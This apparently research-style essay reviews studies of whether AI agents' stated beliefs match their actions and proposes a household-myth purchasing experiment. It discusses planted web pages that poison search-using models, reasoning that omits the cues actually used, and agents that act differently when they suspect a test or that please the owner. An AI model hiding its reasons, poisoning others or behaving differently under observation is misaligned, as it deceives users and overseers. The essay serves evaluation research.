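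Three published figures look more like error rates. The first is from Google's blog post. The second is from a study of AI Overviews that Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. The third is from *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, for which Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) planted web pages on 56 topics with little reliable coverage and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them.

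| | Rate | Would the advice to eat rocks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Google: overviews that break its content policies | Fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries | Probably, if Google judged it harmful |
| Petrova: claims that the cited sources do not support | 1 in 9 | No, because the cited page did recommend rocks |
| Guerra and colleagues: answers in which the planted page appears | 31% | A similar answer would, but every question concerned a data void |

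Google's figure leaves out answers that are wrong but harmless, such as the one about roundabouts. The figure of one in nine measures whether an overview is faithful to its sources, and an overview that faithfully repeats satire passes. The third comes closest to the problem, and it is high. The planted content was cited or used in 29.6 percent of the answers, and 26.8 percent of that content came with a warning. The share of answers that repeated it without one was therefore roughly

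0.296 × (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.22

This rate applies only when someone has planted a page and a user asks about its topic. Estimating a rate for everyday use would require knowing how often people ask such questions. Google calls them uncommon, but it also says that millions of users bring many new searches, and many rare questions can together make up a considerable share of the total.

The incidents are also a biased sample of the kinds of text that mislead models. The advice about rocks and glue made the news because it was obviously absurd. An overview that told someone to put a wet phone in rice would look normal to most readers, and few would screenshot it.

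## Measuring which causal beliefs drive an agent's actions

An agent that adds a bag of rice to an order without mentioning it will attract even less notice than a search overview that recommends rice for drying a phone. To find out whether the agent expects the rice to dry the phone, researchers can ask it, read the reasoning it writes before ordering, or examine the model's internal activity. All three methods can miss what drove the purchase. Changing the prices and the prompt to see what the agent does is more informative, although its choices also depend on its goals. The studies below developed these methods on patients, mazes, warehouses and share prices, not on folk myths.

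### Asking for a probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated beliefs account for its decisions. They gave patient data from four medical tasks to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

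Suppose a model estimates a 30 percent probability of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 20 as ill and 80 as healthy. If the estimate reflects everything the model detected about each patient, illness should be equally common in both groups. If 12 of the 20 are ill but only 18 of the 80 are, the model's diagnoses contain information that its stated probability left out.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the strongest models failed by only a small margin. Using the model's action along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting a patient's condition by about 15 percent for Llama and 5 percent for GPT-5 at high effort. Passing would not have proved much, because a model that outputs random probabilities and acts at random also passes.

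Smolin and Wilder give more reason to trust stated beliefs. They described the same decision to models as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. For example, a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when the chance of illness exceeds 1/(4 + 1) = 20 percent. A test is worth doing above the same threshold if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models switched decisions at different probabilities depending on the description, often at a higher probability for the bet. The strongest model's switching point hardly changed. For the best models, one stated probability predicted the other responses over 90 percent as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining answers.

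These decisions named the uncertain fact, but a request to rescue a phone does not mention rice. Beliefs also shift while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, and about half the variation in the resulting probabilities depended on which line the model had written. An agent questioned in a new conversation may therefore give a different probability than it would have given while shopping.

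### Reasons written before the choice

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that such text explains a decision only if the written steps influence the conclusion and include all the causally important factors. An agent might write that rice is cheap and the owner is in a hurry, when the deciding factor was a web page it had just read.

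Omissions like this are common. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models relied on hints but mentioned them less than 20 percent of the time. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions in which the prompt could conflict with what the model knew. The explanations changed very little with the decision. Explanations for different decisions were about 96 percent as similar to each other as explanations for the same decision.

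Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when a model settles on its answer. They stopped two large reasoning models partway through their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer, either with a probe or by having another model read the text so far. On questions that mostly require recall, the probe could identify the answer long before the other model could. On hard science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed the answer at about the same pace as the probe.

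An agent can recall an answer to whether rice dries phones, so it may have decided before it writes any reasoning. Its written reasoning is better evidence of its beliefs when it revises its thinking partway through. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift.

### Reading a belief from inside the model

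A probe might find beliefs that don't show in a model's written answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained one on the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, while it read descriptions of medical cases. The probe ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2 percent of the time, but the model identified only 45.1 percent of the hazards in its written answers. The paper reports this as a gap of 53 points, although the two figures measure different things. A model that ranked cases perfectly could still miss half the hazards if its threshold for reporting them was high.

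A more basic problem is that a probe can find information the model does not use. It can also make a shallow belief look firm. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary probes classified claims from their prompts as true, even when the model easily abandoned those claims.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) compared reading a model's internals with editing its prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the two inputs "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30, so the misleading names had caused them.

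The researchers then had another model predict whether edits like this one would change a behaviour. None of the three tools they gave it for reading internal activity improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. For an agent that buys rice, the equivalent experiment is to remove a web page or a phrase from the prompt, run the task again many times and count the purchases.

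### A key, a locked door and a wall

Okcu and colleagues used probes, questions and observed choices to study one agent in a small grid world. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, received a text map of the nine-by-nine grid, which contained walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. It had to collect the key, pass through the door and reach the goal, moving one cell at a time. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts.

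They needed estimates of what the agent believed and what it wanted. Probes gave a probability q(s) for each possible state s, meaning the agent's location, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate what the agent wanted, the researchers worked backwards from its moves to values g that would make those moves likely, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. If T(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, the belief–action gap is

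R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where E is the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by q. The first term is the expected value of the best available action under the agent's estimated belief, and the second is that of the action it took.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The probe gives a 70 percent chance that the agent is in cell A and 30 percent that it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, while moving right is worth 1 from either:

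up: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

right: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0

An agent that moves right has a gap of 0.4. The gap is the same even if the agent is actually in B, where moving right is better, because the formula compares the action with the agent's belief, not with the truth.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model was forced to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' estimates of the agent's location became less precise, however. On states the probes had not trained on, their top prediction was within one cell of the true location 95.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 percent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions fit the beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise. The location may still have been represented elsewhere, since the probes read only the last three tokens before the move.

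Part of the gap may come from errors in the estimated values, because a move that suits the agent's real preferences will look inconsistent if the estimates are wrong. The researchers fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after reasoning. The first set predicted 29.2 percent of moves from new states and the second predicted 45.2 percent, while guessing among four directions would get 25 percent. The gap could therefore have fallen partly because the second set of values fitted better.

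The most direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When asked separately whether that direction was blocked, the model correctly said it was. This is the same mismatch as saying that rice doesn't work and buying it anyway. But the researchers chose these decisions because they were failures, so the decisions don't show how often this happens. The question may also have made the model check a part of the map it had ignored when it moved.

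Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the agent preferred as it reasoned, and found that the preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 coincided with a change in whether the model's answers about the map were correct.

The written reasoning still had a strong influence. Adding a sentence that claimed the agent's second choice was right made it switch to that move every time if it had been less than 70 percent sure of its eventual action, and 62.5 percent of the time if it had been at least 95 percent sure. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in under 10 percent of cases. Editing the agent's internal activity to favour a particular move worked 3.6 percent of the time, the same as editing it in a random direction. If shopping agents behave similarly, a confident line such as "rice is the best option" in an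 agent's own notes could affect what it orders more than a belief that a probe can detect.

### Knowing better and acting otherwise

Language models sometimes reason correctly about what to do and then do something else, which researchers call the knowing–doing gap. An early study, *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), measured this gap by having Google's Gemma 2 models play a game in which each of several buttons paid an unknown reward. Good play requires trying unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. The models' reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time, but in 64 percent of those cases they pressed the button that had paid best so far. Further training that rewarded good results narrowed the gap.

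The smallest model also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in its prompt, even when that button gave low rewards. The largest Gemma model mostly avoided this. An agent with the smallest model's tendency might buy rice because the pages it had read mentioned rice often, even if it didn't expect the rice to work.

Newer models still have trouble turning a correct diagnosis into a good decision. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), an agent manages an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems arise, such as a congested port or a failing supplier. Each week, it must write down what it thinks is happening before it places an order. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually within a week.

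The models' results differed far more than their diagnoses. They scored from −0.23 to 0.62 on a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is a program that updates its beliefs exactly. The two models that did worse than the simple rule ran out of stock less often than the others in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, and seem to have overpaid for protection. An agent that knows rice won't fix a wet phone could similarly overspend by booking a repair that costs more than the phone is worth.

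Some of the shortfall may reflect missing knowledge, because the reference program had the exact probabilities of problems starting and ending, while the models had only a description in words.

Other studies find more than one cause. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) attributes errors to failing to combine facts, being distracted by irrelevant cues, or choosing the next sub-goal poorly, depending on the system and situation. For one system, stating the next sub-goal added 16 points, a gain that no amount of extra facts could produce. In *MIRROR* (2026), models could judge their own weak areas better than chance but failed to act on this knowledge in 56.2 percent of cases in those areas. Showing them their scores was not enough, but an external program that rerouted such tasks cut the failure rate by 76 percent.

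How to stop an agent from ordering rice depends on why it does so. An agent that believes rice works needs better information. If it already knows rice doesn't work, more facts may change nothing, and a compulsory check before each purchase would be more useful.

### Confident calls from invented figures

An agent's actions can also change while its stated belief stays almost the same. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a client a prediction with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. Aggarwal counts any prediction as a commitment.

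The models committed in 6.5 percent of cases when given only the question, 14.8 percent when given two past prices, and 54.0 percent when given a full panel of technical indicators with real values. Meanwhile, the average distance of their stated probability from 50 percent grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

In a separate experiment with invented evidence, Aggarwal took 24 events and replaced every figure on the panel with figures from another date, adjusted to agree with each other.

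| What the models saw | Share that committed |
|---|---|
| A sparse panel with a few real figures | 24.5% |
| A full panel of real figures | 37.6% |
| A full panel of invented figures | 36.8% |

The false panel had almost the same effect as the real one. The effect came almost entirely from three Claude models, which committed in 1.4 percent of cases with the sparse panel and 40.3 percent with either full panel. Of the other models, four never committed and three nearly always did.

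The models answered almost perfectly when the figures in the panel could settle the question. They could also recognize an unanswerable question if told to check. An instruction to classify the question before acting reduced commitment with the full real panel from 54.0 to 10.2 percent, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6 percent.

It is less clear that committing was a mistake. Most of the predictions were close to 50 percent, and counting only those at least 15 points away from it lowers the rate with the full real panel from 54.0 to 7.5 percent. A model that reports 53 percent to the client when its belief is 53 percent has not contradicted itself. The prompt also doesn't specify how bad a wrong prediction would be. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) points out that evidence can support a probability without settling the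 right action if the utility is missing.

Even so, the experiment shows that an impressive display can change what a model does without much changing the probability it states. Similarly, a professional-looking table of drying times might lead an agent to buy rice even though it still says rice doesn't work. A test that prices every option would show whether buying the rice was an error.

### What the choice of a repair reveals

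Here is how such a test could work, with invented numbers. A working phone is worth $500 to its owner. Drying it in air is free and saves it with a chance of 0.5. A repair costs c dollars and saves it with a chance of 0.8. Rice costs $2 and saves it with a chance of p, where p is what the agent believes. The agent knows the other figures and can choose only one option. The expected values in dollars are

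air drying: 0.5 × 500 = 250

repair: 0.8 × 500 − c = 400 − c

rice: 500p − 2

Rice beats the repair when 500p − 2 > 400 − c, which means

p > (402 − c) / 500

It beats air drying when 500p − 2 > 250, or p > 0.504.

The experimenter runs the task many times at different repair prices. Suppose the agent books the repair when it costs less than $100 and buys rice when it costs more. At the switch the two options are worth the same to it, so

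p ≈ (402 − 100) / 500 = 0.604

The agent is acting as if rice saves about 60 percent of phones, 10 points more than air drying. An agent that thinks rice works no better than air drying puts the probability that rice saves the phone at p = 0.5 and never buys it. When the price of the repair rises to $150, this second agent switches from repair to air drying.

If the agent never buys rice, we learn only that p is below about 0.504. The agent may think that rice is useless or that it ruins phones. To find out which, the experimenter could offer the agent a $50 credit for using rice, instead of charging $2. Rice is then a better choice than air drying whenever p exceeds 0.4.

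The result can be compared with the agent's stated beliefs. Suppose the agent answers in a separate conversation that rice saves 45 percent of phones, but buys rice when a repair costs $120. By that stated belief, the repair was worth $280 and the rice 0.45 × 500 − 2 = $223, so buying rice lost $57 of expected value. This is a belief–action gap in dollars, calculated from the stated belief instead of the probe's estimate.

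Offering the repair also makes the test much stricter than offering only a bag of rice. Suppose an agent sees a 5 percent chance that rice raises the phone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. The expected gain over air drying is 0.05 × 0.10 × $500 = $2.50, so the agent can reasonably spend $2 on rice while saying that it probably won't help. Choosing rice over a $100 repair requires a much stronger belief that rice works.

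The calculation assumes that the agent values the phone at $500. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the general point that different losses, combined with different beliefs, can explain the same choice. If the agent acts as if the phone is worth V dollars, perhaps because of the photos on it, a switch at price c implies

p = 0.8 − (c − 2) / V

With V = 1,000, the switch at $100 implies p ≈ 0.702 instead of 0.604.

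More runs can separate the value V from the belief. If the experimenter lowers the repair's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7, the price at which the agent switches should fall by 0.1 × V. A drop from $100 to $50 implies that V is $500, and a drop from $100 to zero implies that V is $1,000. This method works only if the agent accepts the stated chances and cares about expected value. A risk-averse agent might pay extra for the repair, and its choices would then understate how likely it thinks rice is to work.

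### A design for testing myths in plans

The proposed design below extends the phone example to many household problems. It is meant to rule out reasons an agent might buy a useless remedy other than believing that it works.

Researchers would start with about 60 problems, such as wet phones, stained shirts and sick house plants. For each problem, they would choose one remedy that works, one that is a folk myth and one that people recommend only as a joke. All three should cost about the same, be equally easy to order and appear about equally often on the web. Frequency is the hardest to match, because few joke remedies are as widespread as the myth that putting a wet phone in rice dries it out.

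The task would never name a remedy. For the phone, the agent might get $200 in a shop account and be told to get the phone working again, with any unspent money going back to the owner. The price of a proper repair would vary between runs. Some runs would state the chances of success for repair and air drying, as in the calculation above. Others would leave them out, because such figures make the task look like a puzzle.

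In a new conversation, the researchers would ask the same model how many phones out of 100 would recover with each treatment, including air drying alone. They would ask this separately so that the question doesn't remind the agent of the myth. The relevant measure is the difference between the model's answers for rice and for air drying.

Some runs would test what the agent remembers from training. In others, a web search would return a page recommending one of the remedies. Researchers would write the recommendation for each remedy, true or false, as a repair manual entry, a family saying and a forum joke. They would attribute each version to a reputable site in some runs and an anonymous one in others.

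Several controls would address other explanations:

- **Obeying the user.** In some runs the owner mentions hoping that rice will work, in some the owner doubts it, and in most the owner says nothing. Another version involves a warehouse of returned phones, so there is no owner to please.
- **Caution.** The shop also sells a $2 bag of aquarium gravel, described as something to bury the phone in. Gravel has no reputation for drying phones, so an agent that buys it as often as rice is probably trying anything cheap.
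- **Failing to use what it knows.** Some agents must write down and check the assumption behind each purchase. Others get an equally long instruction to be thorough, as in Aggarwal's experiment.
- **Awareness of being tested.** The same request appears either alone or in the middle of a long, ordinary history of errands, and the researchers check the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests.

Researchers would need about 200 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between buying rates of 10 and 20 percent. Repeating the phone task 200 times would give a good estimate for the rice myth but little information about other myths, so the analysis should treat each problem, not each run, as a separate piece of evidence.

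### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes the myth | It passes up a cheap repair for rice, even in the warehouse, and rates rice above air drying when asked | It buys no more rice than gravel |
| It knows better but doesn't use the knowledge | It rejects rice when asked, buys it anyway, and stops when it must check its assumptions | It keeps buying rice after the check |
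| It wants to please the owner | Its purchases follow the owner's stated hopes | It buys as much rice for the warehouse |
| It is being cautious | It buys gravel too, and stops buying either when the price rises to $20 | It gives up a good repair to buy rice |
| It repeats familiar wording | Rephrasing the request changes its purchases, but changing the prices does not | It switches at the same repair price however the request is worded |
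| It takes a joke as fact | It follows a false claim as often when a page presents it as a joke as when the page is earnest | It follows only the earnest version |
| It behaves differently in tests | It buys rice among ordinary errands but not in the bare task | It buys equally often in both |

More than one explanation can be true of the same agent. It might weakly believe that rice works and also want to please the owner. It would then buy more rice when the owner's hopes were higher, but would still buy some in the warehouse. The size of each change is therefore more informative than whether a change occurs.

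Interpreting the results for jokes requires a comparison with true remedies told as jokes. An agent that avoids the false claims but follows the true ones is judging the content. If it avoids both, it is reacting to the tone and would also ignore accurate advice in a humorous repair guide.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the agent knows it is being tested. If it buys rice equally often in both settings, it may have recognized both as tests, or neither. Its written reasoning can't show which, because a model can rely on a cue without mentioning it. Records of purchases by agents in ordinary use would help, if the agents' owners agreed and had not asked for the remedy themselves.
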